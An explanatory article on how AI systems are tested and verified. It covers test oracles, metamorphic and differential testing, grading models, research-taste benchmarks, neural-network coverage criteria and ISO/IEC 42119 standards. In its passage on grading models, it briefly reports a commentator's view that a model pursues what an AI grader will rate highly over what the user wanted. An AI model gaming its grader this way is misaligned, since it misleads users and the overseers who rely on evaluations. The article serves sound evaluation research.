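# Testing and verifying AI systems, and how far the results can be trusted

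## What a test or a proof of an AI system claims

Testing and formal verification are the two main ways to gather evidence that an artificial intelligence (AI) system behaves as it should. A tester runs the system on chosen inputs and checks the outputs. Formal verification proves mathematically that a statement about the system's behaviour holds for every input in a set, including inputs nobody has tried. Software engineers used both methods on ordinary programs long before anyone applied them to AI, and research on applying them to AI is fairly new. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 144 papers on testing systems that learn from data and found that 85% of the literature had appeared since 2016. About 120 of the papers dealt with systems that learn from labelled examples, and only one tested a system that learns by trial and reward.

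### What a trained network is

Most current AI systems run on neural networks. A neural network is a long arithmetic formula whose inputs are numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or codes that stand for pieces of text. Each unit, called a neuron, multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple function to the sum. A common function, the ReLU, changes negative sums to zero and leaves other sums unchanged. Neurons are arranged in layers, each passing its results to the next. The last layer produces the output, such as a score for every possible label of the photograph or every possible next piece of text.

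An automatic training procedure sets a network's weights, adjusting them in small steps until the outputs on a large set of examples come close to the desired ones. Reading a network is therefore very different from reading ordinary code, where a colleague can compare a rule such as "if the altitude is below 300 metres, sound the alarm" with the requirements. Felderer and Ramler (2021), in *Quality Assurance for AI-based Systems*, describe learning as the exact opposite of conventional development. Conventional developers know the rules before they build the system, and testers check whether the code follows them. A learning algorithm searches the data for rules that connect inputs to outputs, and at the outset it is usually unclear whether it will find adequate ones. Testers also can't easily take the network apart and test the pieces. Zhang and colleagues point out that low accuracy typically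 comes from a combination of the training data, the learning program and the underlying software library.

Even a tiny network shows the difficulty. Take one input, x, between 0 and 1, and three ReLU neurons that produce the output

y = max(0, 10x − 4) − 2 · max(0, 10x − 5) + max(0, 10x − 6).

Suppose the designers want the network's output, y, never to exceed 0.5. All nine weights and biases are visible, but a reader can't tell by looking at them what the network is for or whether it meets this requirement. A tester who tries x = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 gets an output of 0 every time. At x = 0.5, however, the output is 1. The graph is flat except for a narrow spike between 0.4 and 0.6, which all six tests missed.

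A proof about this network is also short. Each neuron puts one bend in the graph, at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The graph is straight between bends, and a straight segment is highest at one of its ends, so it is enough to compute y at the three bends and at the two ends of the interval. At the bends y is 0, 1 and 0, and at both ends of the interval it is 0. These five calculations prove that y is at most 1 for all of the infinitely many inputs from 0 to 1. With thousands of neurons, the number of straight pieces can grow beyond what any computer could list, so practical proof methods have to avoid listing them all.

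### Testing, verification and validation

A property is a precise statement about a system's behaviour, such as "the output y is at most 0.5 for every input x from 0 to 1". A system's specification is the set of properties it must have. A counterexample is an input on which the system violates a property. For example, x = 0.5 is a counterexample to the property above if the system's output there is greater than 0.5.

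Testing means running a system on chosen inputs and judging each output. The means of judging is called the test oracle, and it can be a known answer, a rule, a program, a person or another model. Formal verification means proving or disproving that a property holds for every input in a set, normally using a program called a verifier. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, so one that always answers "don't know" is sound but useless. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property that it can express.

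Validation concerns whether the specification was the right one. *Artificial intelligence* (2025), Part 2 of a series on testing AI from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines verification as confirmation, by objective evidence, that a system fulfils its specified requirements, and validation as confirmation that it fulfils the requirements of a specific intended use. A collision-avoidance system for aircraft can meet every specified requirement and still be unfit for use if those requirements don't account for helicopters.

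Neighbouring fields use these words differently. In the ISO/IEC sense, any objective evidence can support verification, including a passed test, whereas "formal verification" always means proof. Felderer and Ramler note that software engineers use "testing" to mean a search for defects, while machine-learning researchers usually mean measuring accuracy on examples held back from training. ISO/IEC define "validation data" as data for comparing candidate models during development, separate from the test data used to assess the final one, so the term has little to do with validation. The draft of Part 3 in the same series, which shares the title *Artificial intelligence* (2025), groups formal methods with simulation and benchmarking as "verification and validation analysis", and treats the whole group as a complement to testing. In what follows, running a system in a simulator or on benchmark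 tasks counts as testing, because it also gives evidence in the form of outputs on particular inputs.

### The parts of a result

Whether it comes from a test or a proof, every result has the same five parts:

- a version, meaning one fixed state of the system: its weights, its instructions and the software that runs it
- a set of inputs
- a property
- a method
- a strength, such as "in these 500 cases", "with 95% confidence" or "for every input in this set".

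A single statement often specifies both the inputs and the property. ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3 expresses a property of a network f as a condition on the inputs x, the computation y = f(x), and a condition on the outputs y. In its example, f is an image classifier, and if x is a slightly lighter or darker copy of a certain photograph of a dog, then y must still be "dog".

Two very different systems show how the parts work. One is a small network for avoiding collisions between aircraft, of a kind that researchers have verified. It takes in the distance, direction, headings and speeds of two aircraft and scores each of several pieces of advice, from "turn hard left" to "clear of conflict". The other is a language model that writes programs on request. The figures for the language model are invented.

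| Part | Collision-avoidance network | Language model that writes code |
|---|---|---|
| Version | One file of weights and the software that runs it | One set of weights, the operator's standing instructions, and the software that runs the model, including its setting for randomness |
| Inputs | Every combination of readings in which the other aircraft is near, straight ahead and approaching | 500 programming tasks, drawn at random from a large pool |
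| Property | "Clear of conflict" never gets the best score | The program passes all the checks that come with the task |
| Method | A verifier proves that no counterexample exists | Testers run each program once against its checks |
| Strength | Every input in the set | 430 of the 500 tasks; with 95% confidence, between 83% and 89% of the pool |

The result of 430 out of 500 tasks describes only those 500 and, on its own, implies nothing about any other task. The range from 83% to 89% applies to the whole pool the tasks were drawn from, but only because the draw was random. If the pool contains short exercises and customers bring large, messy projects, the range does not apply to those projects. The proof holds without exception for its set of inputs but gives no information about inputs outside that set, such as an aircraft approaching from the side.

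A proof is not always preferable to a test. People want a coding model to write programs that do what the user wanted, but nobody knows how to express that property as a condition on numbers. Felderer and Ramler observe that users accept a system with 99% accuracy even though it fails in about one run out of a hundred, whereas conventional testing treats any wrong output as a defect to fix. For many learned systems the useful property is therefore a rate, such as "at least 85% of programs pass". One bad output does not disprove a rate, though one counterexample would disprove the collision-avoidance property.

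People tend to leave out parts of a claim when they report results. "The network is verified" omits the inputs and the property, and "the model scores 86%" omits nearly everything. The parts can also change during the work. When a verifier can neither prove nor disprove a property, ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3 recommends strengthening the condition on the inputs, the condition on the outputs, or both, and trying again. A stronger condition on the inputs admits fewer of them, so the final proof may be flawless but cover fewer situations than the engineers intended. Readers therefore need the final conditions, and ideally the original ones too.

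### Four ways a result can mislead

A result can be a false pass or a false failure, it can be about the wrong property, or it can be out of date. The following sections cover these problems in turn.

A false pass is a report that the system meets the property when it does not. A tester of the three-neuron network makes this mistake by concluding from six good outputs that y stays below 0.5 on the whole interval, when the outputs only show that it did so at those six points. With the coding model, a false pass is more likely to come from the oracle. For example, a sorting program that deletes repeated entries will pass its checks if none of them contains a repeated entry. A proof can also give a false pass, because the verifier is a program and can have bugs.

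The opposite error, a false failure, is a report that the system violates a property when it actually meets it. For example, a check that requires results in one order, when the task doesn't specify an order, rejects correct programs. In formal verification, false failures usually come from approximation. To save computing time, some verifiers replace the network with a simpler one that allows every behaviour of the original and some extra ones. If the simpler network has the property, so does the original. If it doesn't, the violation may be one of the extra behaviours, which would make the counterexample spurious. An engineer who reports a spurious counterexample as real produces a false failure. The remedy in ISO/IEC's draft is to make the simplified network more accurate and repeat the process.

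A correct result can still mislead if the property tested is not the one that matters. In the dog photograph example, a classifier that answers "dog" to every picture keeps its answer when the light changes, and a verifier would rightly prove this. Validity is the degree to which a test measures what people use its result to claim, and this proof has no validity as evidence that the classifier works. The problem is worst with broad words such as "safe". Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, explains in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built. Any gap between those tests and the harms people worry about is also a gap in the claim.

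Finally, a result can be out of date because the system or its inputs have changed. Companies retrain models, edit their instructions and update the software around them, and some systems keep learning while in use, so there is hardly a fixed version for a result to describe. Inputs change as a system's surroundings change. ISO/IEC's draft gives the example of self-driving cars, which engineers have tested in traffic made up mostly of human drivers. As more cars drive themselves, traffic will behave differently, and it can be hard to know in advance what the right outcome of a test should be. A distribution shift is a change in the kinds of inputs a system receives, compared with those in its training or tests. ISO/IEC use "concept drift" for a narrower case, in which the statistics of the input data change over time and performance drops as a result.

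A change in the inputs a system receives can make a sampled pass rate out of date without affecting a proof that covers all of those inputs. The proof about the collision-avoidance network covered every close head-on encounter between aircraft, so it would still hold if such encounters became ten times as common. The 86% pass rate came from a random sample, so if users begin to send harder tasks, it may be wrong by the following week even though the model hasn't changed. If a system's weights change, neither kind of result applies to the new version until someone shows that the old evidence carries over.

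### The ISO/IEC 42119 standards

The ISO/IEC definitions above belong to the 42119 series, the current international effort to standardise AI testing. As of June 2026, ISO's work programme listed four parts, of which only Part 2, the overview, had been published. It came out in November 2025 as a technical specification, a grade below a full international standard. Part 2 adapts an older series on general software testing. Under its approach, testers first list the risks, then rank them by likelihood and severity and choose tests accordingly. Part 2 adds data quality testing and model testing to the usual stages of software testing, and calls for testers to repeat the initial model tests periodically once the system is in use.

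Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), on formal methods, simulation and evaluation, has taken longer. A final draft went to a vote in the summer of 2025 and back to the committee that October. ISO/IEC registered a second final draft for approval on 6 February 2026, and in August the American standards institute ANSI still listed Part 3 as a draft, so its wording may still change. ISO and IEC have already published a separate standard, 24029-2, on using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks.

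The remaining parts are at an earlier stage. Part 7 covers red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Work on it began in April 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN. Part 8 is closest to the coding model because it covers systems that generate text in response to prompts. Singapore proposed it, with a focus on benchmarking and red teaming, according to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems*. ISO/IEC's project page lists a working-group draft.

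## Judging outputs when the right answer is unknown

After running a system, a tester has to decide whether the output is right. For most inputs to a learned system, there is no known correct answer to compare it with, which testers call the oracle problem. The problem is older than modern AI. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) cites a 1982 account by Weyuker of conventional programs that were "non-testable" for the same reason.

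The problem is severe for learned systems. *Testing Deep Learning Models* (2022) points out that the possible inputs are practically infinite, so nobody can write down the expected output for each. People can label examples by hand. Photographs and texts to test on are nearly free, but labelling each one correctly takes time, and *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) notes that it often takes specialist knowledge too.

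A few kinds of task can be checked automatically even when the right answer is unknown. A small program can check a formal mathematical proof, and coding tasks often come with tests that run the code. For other tasks, testers can compare the system's outputs with one another or with those of other systems, or have a person or a model judge them.

### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing, which dates from 1998, checks whether a system's answers to related inputs fit together. For example, replacing a word with a synonym should not change whether a system classes a review as positive, to take a case from *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026). The rule that connects the inputs and outputs is a metamorphic relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define it for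 a system f as an implication over two or more inputs:

R_in(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)), with n ≥ 2.

If the inputs stand in the relation R_in, the outputs must stand in the relation R_out. With two inputs, a test runs as follows:

1. Take any input x₁. It needs no label.
2. Transform it into a second input x₂ so that R_in holds, for instance by paraphrasing it.
3. Run the system on both, with the same instructions each time.
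4. Report a violation if R_out does not hold, for instance if the answers differ.

Cho and colleagues report a case in which GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, was asked whether one statement follows from another. It answered "neutral" (it neither follows nor conflicts) to the original wording and "entailment" (it follows) to a paraphrase. The two answers can't both be right, so the test exposed an error without anyone having to work out the correct answer. Here "neutral" was correct, because the first statement didn't establish that a man was performing. He could have been playing at home.

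Many relations require the two answers to be the same, but others require them to differ or to change in a particular direction. Adding a negation to a yes-or-no question should change the answer, and adding a cheerful sentence to a review should make its sentiment score more positive.

A false pass occurs when the system is consistently wrong. A classifier that answers "dog" to every picture satisfies any relation that requires equal answers. A more realistic example is a language model that has learned a false date and repeats it however the tester words the question.

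False failures often come from a relation that does not always hold. Suppose testers check a classifier of handwritten digits with the rule that rotating an image does not change its label. The rule is reasonable for a rotation of ten degrees, but a half turn makes a 6 into a 9. A good classifier then outputs "6" for the original and "9" for the rotated image, and the test reports a violation, while a bad classifier that outputs "6" both times passes. The testers could allow only small rotations, but then they would learn nothing about large ones. They could also leave out the sixes and nines, but someone would first have to identify those images, which requires the labels the testers lack.

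Subtler versions of this problem are common in language. One relation in Cho and colleagues' catalogue is that deleting characters from a text should leave the answer unchanged, but deleting one letter can change the meaning, as when "friend" becomes "fiend".

### How many reported violations are genuine

Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers, found 44 that stated metamorphic relations for language tasks, and collected 191 distinct relations. They turned 36 of these into automatic tests and applied them to four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one statement follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two things in a text. Each task used 1,000 inputs from public datasets. They tested GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1 and the open model Hermes 2. All three models date from 2023 or 2024, so the failure rates don't describe current models, though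 the weaknesses of metamorphic testing probably carry over.

Violations occurred in 18% of 561,267 tests, and in 14% of those on GPT-4. The rate varied much more between relations than between models. Paraphrasing the input produced violations in 17% of tests, while several relations involving chains of logical implication produced almost none. The highest rate, 80%, came from swapping two things in a one-way relationship. If a model outputs that A is the parent company of B, swapping A and B should reverse the relationship in its output, but usually did not.

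A high violation rate does not always mean the model is bad. Under another relation, the answer should change when the tester removes keywords from the text, and 39% of those tests ended in a violation. But a very positive review can still be very positive after losing several keywords, in which case the unchanged answer is correct.

Cho and colleagues examined 937 of the violations by hand to find out how many were genuine. They report in their introduction "an average true positive (FP) rate of around 60%", which is ambiguous because FP normally stands for false positive. The more natural reading is that about 60% of the violations were genuine and 40% were false alarms, but it could be the other way round. If the sample was typical, genuine failures made up about 11% of all tests on the first reading and 7% on the second, well below the headline 18%. They attribute most of the false alarms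 to the ambiguity of language, and found that the share of false alarms was similar to that in earlier work on other language software.

Comparing free-text answers introduced more errors. A small language model scored how similar two answers were in meaning, and the test treated answers scoring above 0.8 as the same. Cho and colleagues chose their cut-offs to reduce false alarms, accepting that they would miss 25% of the genuine violations in a trial sample.

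Because the datasets were labelled, the experiment also indicates how often the method misses errors. Averaged over the relations, the model's first answer disagreed with the label but the relation still held in 26% of tests. In another 10%, the first answer disagreed with the label and the relation was violated. The metamorphic tests therefore flagged fewer than three in ten of the answers that were wrong according to the labels. In a further 11% of all tests, the first answer matched the label but the relation was violated. Some of these violations were real faults that would have been missed by checking only the answer to the original input against its label.

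A violation is best treated as a possible error for someone to check, and a pass is weak evidence that the answers are right. In conventional software, a failed test leads to a place in the code. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) observes that in an AI system, the cause of even a confirmed violation may lie somewhere in billions of parameters. Developers can reword the instructions or filter the outputs without finding that cause.

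### Differential testing

In differential testing, the tester gives the same input to several systems that do the same job and treats a disagreement as a sign that at least one is wrong. Zhang and colleagues call this cross-referencing and list it among the popular oracles for machine learning. DeepXplore, an early tool for testing neural networks, searched for inputs on which several networks disagreed.

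Comparing the outputs of several systems works best when the systems make different mistakes. Suppose three image classifiers each mislabel 100 of 1,000 pictures. If their errors are unrelated, all three should be wrong together on only about one picture, so nearly every error shows up as a disagreement. Now suppose all three learned from data in which wolves were mislabelled as huskies, and 80 of each classifier's 100 errors are the same 80 wolves. The comparison misses these errors because all three classifiers give the same wrong answer. Seven more classifiers trained on the same data would give that answer too, so adding them would not expose the errors.

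Several implementations of one specification can contain the same error, as *Software Testing for Machine Learning* notes, citing a 1986 paper by Knight and Leveson. Shared errors are hard to rule out in language models because developers draw on much of the same public text and some train new models on the outputs of older ones. Agreement between models is strongest as evidence when their data and methods really differ, but outsiders often can't establish whether they do.

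False failures have two main causes here. The system under test may be right when the others are wrong, in which case a majority vote will count against the only correct answer. There may also be several acceptable answers. Two good translations of a sentence seldom match word for word, so the tester needs a way to decide whether they mean the same thing, which is a smaller version of the oracle problem.

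### Human graders and grading models

A tester can learn little about the quality of an essay, a summary or a research plan by comparing outputs, because consistency is a small part of what makes such work good. A person or a grading model has to judge the output itself. A grading model is a language model that receives the output, usually with written criteria, and returns a score or a preference.

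People give false passes when a mistake is hard to see. An Anthropic research post on automated safety research cites Bowkis and colleagues (2026), who argue that an AI researcher can be dangerous on hard-to-supervise tasks because flawed human judgement lets its errors through. People also reject good work, for example because they misread it. Grading models are cheaper and don't tire, but they can respond to features unrelated to quality, such as which of two answers comes first. A system can also learn to produce whatever a grader rewards. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, not a measurement, but if it is right, a grading model's false passes will be concentrated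 among the outputs that look best.

The usual way to check a grading model is to count how often its verdicts match those of experts, but a high agreement rate can be misleading. Suppose experts accept 90 of 100 answers. A grader that accepts everything agrees with them 90% of the time, even though it passes every bad answer. Interpreting an agreement rate therefore requires knowing both the rate a grader would reach by always giving the most common verdict and the rate at which experts agree with each other.

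A grader can rank models correctly and still be a poor guide to whether a particular answer is good. In *EigenBench*, Chang and colleagues (2026) had language models judge one another's value-related behaviour without any answer labels. They report that the results align closely with human judgements, and that the method also recovered the ranking of models on GPQA, a set of hard science questions with known answers. But a ranking pools many verdicts, so errors that affect all the models equally cancel out.

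### TASTE: grading research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) presents a benchmark of how well grading models make single judgements that no mechanical check can settle. For each item, a model reads two proposals for experiments in AI safety and chooses the better one. The right answer is the one that an experienced researcher preferred.

Baig and colleagues had the language model Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Among revised preferences in which the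 researcher reported strong confidence, agreement was 68%.

Transcripts of the discussions show why they disagreed. In 17% of the disagreements one of the two had misread the proposal, and in 9% one was unaware of relevant earlier work, problems that talking can fix. But 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how widely a technique would work, and 21% came from different views of how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility, a question that may have no right answer.

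For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. They used no proposal more than ten times, which left 92 pairs. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal in an estimated 77% of cases. The benchmark uses this figure as the human result.

The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time. The others scored as low as about 41%, all within the range that guessing could produce. The 60% could also be luck, because guessing on 92 pairs gives a score between roughly 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, and with 19 models, one score near the top of that range would not be surprising. There is some evidence that it was more than luck. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and it rose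 by the same amount when the model scored one proposal at a time.

Two of the models' biases stood out. Swapping the order of the proposals changed a model's stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points. The models also focused on how well a proposal answered the research question, although they were instructed not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

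The 60% and the 77% measure agreement with one confident researcher, and nobody has run the proposed experiments to see who was right. A model could in principle disagree with the labels because its judgement was better. The labels were also made quickly. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had around ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and argued that neither they nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The benchmark also keeps only clear-cut pairs, so it leaves out the close calls that made up most of the original disagreements and that a grader would face in practice.

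Models do far better when an experiment decides the score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended research problems in AI development. Each model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate AI agent wrote the code for all of them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half the computing power that the best human expert on each task had used to reach the same score (a factor of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37). GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken the lead, according to Mowshowitz, who adds that the benchmark has drawn serious criticism and that leaked material may have helped the score.

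The best model can thus outdo experts on one test of "research taste" while nearly every model scores close to chance on another. The tests measure different skills, since the model is given a problem in TasteVal but must judge which problem and plan are worth pursuing in TASTE. The oracles may also explain part of the difference. A bad choice of experiment lowers the score in TasteVal, regardless of who thought it was a good idea. In TASTE, a model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points where it disagreed with them.

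## Whether coverage shows that a test suite is good

An oracle checks one output at a time. A tester also has to decide whether the whole collection of tests, the test suite, leaves important behaviour untested. A test adequacy criterion is a rule for deciding this. Most such rules measure coverage, which is how much of a system, or of its possible inputs, the suite has exercised.

### Code coverage

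For ordinary software, the simplest criterion is statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that at least one test has run. For example, if a program sounds an alarm below an altitude of 300 metres but every test uses a higher altitude, the alarm statement never runs, and the tester can see which line to test next.

Safety standards for aircraft software require a stricter measure called modified condition/decision coverage, in which tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the alarm should sound only when the aircraft is low and its wheels are up. The suite then needs one pair of tests that differ only in whether the aircraft is low, and another pair that differ only in whether its wheels are up. In each pair, the alarm must sound in one test and stay silent in the other.

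Full coverage doesn't prove a program correct. If a programmer typed a distance threshold as 200 metres instead of 300, tests at 100 and 1,000 metres would run every statement and miss the mistake. Low coverage is still a useful warning, because it means the tests never ran much of the code.

Code coverage gives almost no warning that a neural network has been poorly tested. The program does the same multiplications, additions and other simple functions in the same order for every input, and what the network has learned is stored in its weights, not in the code. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) measured code coverage on 15 networks that classified images, steered cars or detected malware. Ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to run 100% of the code for every network.

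### Neuron coverage and its refinements

Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead of statements. A neuron is covered if its output exceeds a threshold t for at least one input in the suite. For a suite T and a network with a set of neurons N,

neuron coverage = (number of neurons n in N with out(n, x) > t for some x in T) / (number of neurons in N).

With a threshold of 0.75, the ten random inputs covered between 0.3% and 33.1% of the neurons, depending on the network. Pei and colleagues concluded that neuron coverage is a much better measure than code coverage. Neuron coverage does leave more room for improvement, but that doesn't establish that a suite with a higher score is better.

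The three-neuron network from the first section shows how the two can come apart. Its output y should never exceed 0.5, but it has a spike at x = 0.5. With a threshold of 0, three possible tests give these results:

| Input | Outputs of the three neurons | Neuron coverage | Final output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0% | 0 |
| x = 0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 33% | 1 (violation) |
| x = 1 | 6, 5, 4 | 100% | 0 |

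A test suite containing only x = 1 covers every neuron but misses the fault, while one containing only x = 0.5 covers a third of the neurons and exposes it.

Later criteria use more of the information in each neuron's output. K-multisection coverage divides the range of each neuron's outputs on the training data into k equal sections and reports the share of all sections that the suite has reached. Suppose the training inputs for the small network ran from 0 to 1, and k is 10. The six evenly spaced tests that missed the spike reach only 11 of the 30 sections. One of the empty sections covers outputs of the first neuron between 0.6 and 1.2. Only an x between 0.46 and 0.52 can fill it, and every such x violates the property, so full coverage by this criterion would have exposed the fault. The fault is easy to expose this way in the small network because a positive output from the first neuron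 identifies the input exactly. In a large network, a huge number of inputs can give one neuron the same output, and perhaps only a few of them fail.

Boundary coverage counts neurons whose outputs go outside their training range, so it rewards unusual inputs. The failing input x = 0.5 keeps every neuron's output within its training range, so it would add nothing to the score. Surprise coverage measures how far an input's whole pattern of neuron outputs is from the patterns in the training data. It sorts these distances into buckets and counts the buckets that contain at least one input from the suite, so a high score requires inputs at many different distances from the training data.

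Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, adapted the aircraft criterion to pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. In their strictest version, two inputs cover a pair if changing from one input to the other switches the first neuron on or off, no other neuron in its layer switches, and the second neuron switches too.

### Why high coverage should find faults

The case for all these criteria rests on two premises:

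1. Faults hide in behaviour that no test has exercised.
2. Neuron outputs stand for behaviour, so new neuron outputs mean newly exercised behaviour.

If both hold, a suite with higher coverage should find more faults.

The first premise comes from ordinary software and is plausible for networks too. The second is harder to defend. Pei and colleagues supported it with an experiment on LeNet-5, a classifier of handwritten digits with 268 neurons. Each image activated about 84 of them. Two images of the same digit had 74 active neurons in common on average, while images of different digits had 46. Neuron outputs therefore reflect what kind of input the network received, but we can infer little from this about whether its answer is correct.

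Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, point out that testers of ordinary software assume that inputs that exercise the same code will either all pass or all fail. Adversarial examples don't fit this assumption. They are inputs that someone has altered very slightly, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a neural network changes its answer. The network can therefore pass on the original input and fail on a nearly identical one.

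Neuron coverage can also miss errors that involve combinations of neurons. Pei and colleagues imagine a network that mistakes a clown for a car because few of its training images showed a red nose. A tester using neuron coverage would have no reason to add a picture of the clown, because pictures of an ordinary face and a red car would already cover the "nose" and "red" neurons.

### Experiments on image classifiers

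Early experiments showed that neuron coverage can easily reach its maximum. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon and Fleming (2019) covered all 52 neurons of LeNet-1, a small digit classifier, with two inputs from a search for unusual cases. They found many more failures after coverage had reached 100%. Coverage depends heavily on the threshold. Sekhon and Fleming used 0, but at Pei and colleagues' threshold of 0.75, the entire test set of 10,000 digits covered just 57.7% of LeNet-1's neurons.

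Sekhon and Fleming also cite a finding by Sun and colleagues that 25 random images give close to 100% neuron coverage. But the images may not have produced that coverage by themselves. Mani, Tamilselvam and colleagues (2019) report in *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization* that when an image left a neuron inactive, the experimenters sampled a value for it between 0 and 0.1. In Sekhon and Fleming's own test, ten random images covered an average of 30.5% of neurons across three digit classifiers.

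Even if full coverage is easy to reach, scores below the maximum could still be informative, so later studies looked for correlations. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 25 image classifiers and retrained each one separately on adversarial examples from three kinds of attack, giving 100 networks in total. They computed eight coverage criteria and two measures of robustness, which is how well a network's answers withstand small changes to the input. Coverage and robustness had only a limited correlation, and improving coverage did not improve robustness. This is evidence against the idea that developers can make a network robust by testing and retraining it for coverage. It is less direct evidence about whether a high-coverage suite finds more faults, because robustness is a property of the network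 rather than the test suite.

Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) found that neuron coverage was not strongly correlated with defect detection, according to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021), whose own results agreed. Aghababaeyan and colleagues later tested five networks on four sets of natural images, which had not been altered to cause errors. Because many misclassified images may share one cause, the researchers counted each cluster of similar errors as one fault. They found no correlation between coverage and the number of faults a test suite revealed.

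### Unrealistic test inputs

Many of the favourable results for coverage came from adversarial examples, which Aghababaeyan and colleagues describe as mostly unrealistic. Yuan and colleagues added noise from an adversarial attack to 1,000 images, but kept it too weak to change the network's answers. On one network, these images raised boundary coverage by 3.33 percentage points beyond the level reached with the training data, while the full test set of 10,000 ordinary images added nothing. The increase came from the noise, since the altered images caused no new errors.

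Unrealistic inputs also cause false failures. As with metamorphic testing, altering an input can change its right answer or leave it without one. If a tool searching for higher coverage darkens a photograph of a road until it is black, no steering direction is right, so a steering network's output for that image is not evidence of a fault.

Automatic filters only partly solve this problem. Yuan and colleagues accepted an altered image if fewer than 20% of its pixels had changed, or if no pixel had changed by more than 40% of the brightness scale. In a 32-by-32-pixel image, the first condition would allow a solid 14-by-14 block to change, which could hide the head of the animal the network is supposed to recognise. A count of failures on generated inputs is therefore hard to interpret unless someone has checked that the inputs are still valid.

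### Measuring whole layers

Yuan and colleagues argued that the older criteria failed because they treated neurons one at a time and reduced their outputs to a few categories. Their alternative, NLC, measures how widely the outputs of a whole layer spread and how its neurons vary together. For a layer with m neurons, let cᵢⱼ be the covariance of neurons i and j over the test suite, which is large when the two rise and fall together. When i and j are the same neuron, it is simply that neuron's variance. The layer's score is

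(1/m²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |cᵢⱼ|,

and NLC adds up the scores of all the layers.

To test NLC, Yuan and colleagues compared three test suites. One was an ordinary test set, and the other two consisted of noisy copies of just 100 images, one as large as the test set and the other ten times larger. A good measure of diversity should rank the ordinary set first and the smaller set of copies last. On the ResNet50 network, the NLC scores were 1.03 for the ordinary set, 0.47 for the larger set of copies and 0.05 for the smaller one. Neuron coverage instead rose most for the larger set of copies, by 4.54 percentage points, compared with 2.15 for the ordinary set. NLC also rose sharply on adversarial examples, and using it to guide how new images were generated produced a higher rate of errors than random changes or any of the rival criteria.

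### Input diversity and mutation testing

Testers who want a varied suite can measure the variety of its inputs without looking inside the network under test. Aghababaeyan and colleagues did this with a measure called geometric diversity. A separate, ready-made network turns each image into a row of numbers describing its features, and the rows form a matrix V. The diversity score is det(V·Vᵀ), the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. Two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 1, while two with features (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) score 0.01. Exact duplicates score 0.

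Geometric diversity correlated positively with the number of faults and far outperformed the coverage criteria, while taking less time to compute. Some of this advantage may come from how faults were counted, because Aghababaeyan and colleagues used image features both to measure diversity and to group errors into faults. Errors on images with very different features are likely to fall into different clusters and so count as separate faults.

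In mutation testing, the tester makes many slightly altered copies of the system, called mutants, and runs the test suite on each one. The mutation score is the share of mutants whose output differs from the original's on at least one test. For neural networks, the tester can alter the training data or change the trained network directly. In the three-neuron network, for example, multiplying the three output weights by five makes the spike five times taller. This mutant still outputs 0 on all six evenly spaced tests, so they don't detect it, even though they have 100% neuron coverage. A test at x = 0.5 would detect it.

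The tester can compare a mutant with the original model without labels, but still needs an oracle to decide whether the original's outputs are correct. Mutants may also differ from the faults that training produces. A suite could detect every change to a classifier's weights and still miss that the classifier mistakes wolves for huskies, if the test labels contain the same mistake as the training data.

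### Language models and agents

Most of this research concerned small image classifiers. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven coverage criteria, including two versions of NLC, on language models. The largest was the seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, a 2023 model far smaller than current leading models. A language model processes text piece by piece, so they averaged each neuron's output over the whole input.

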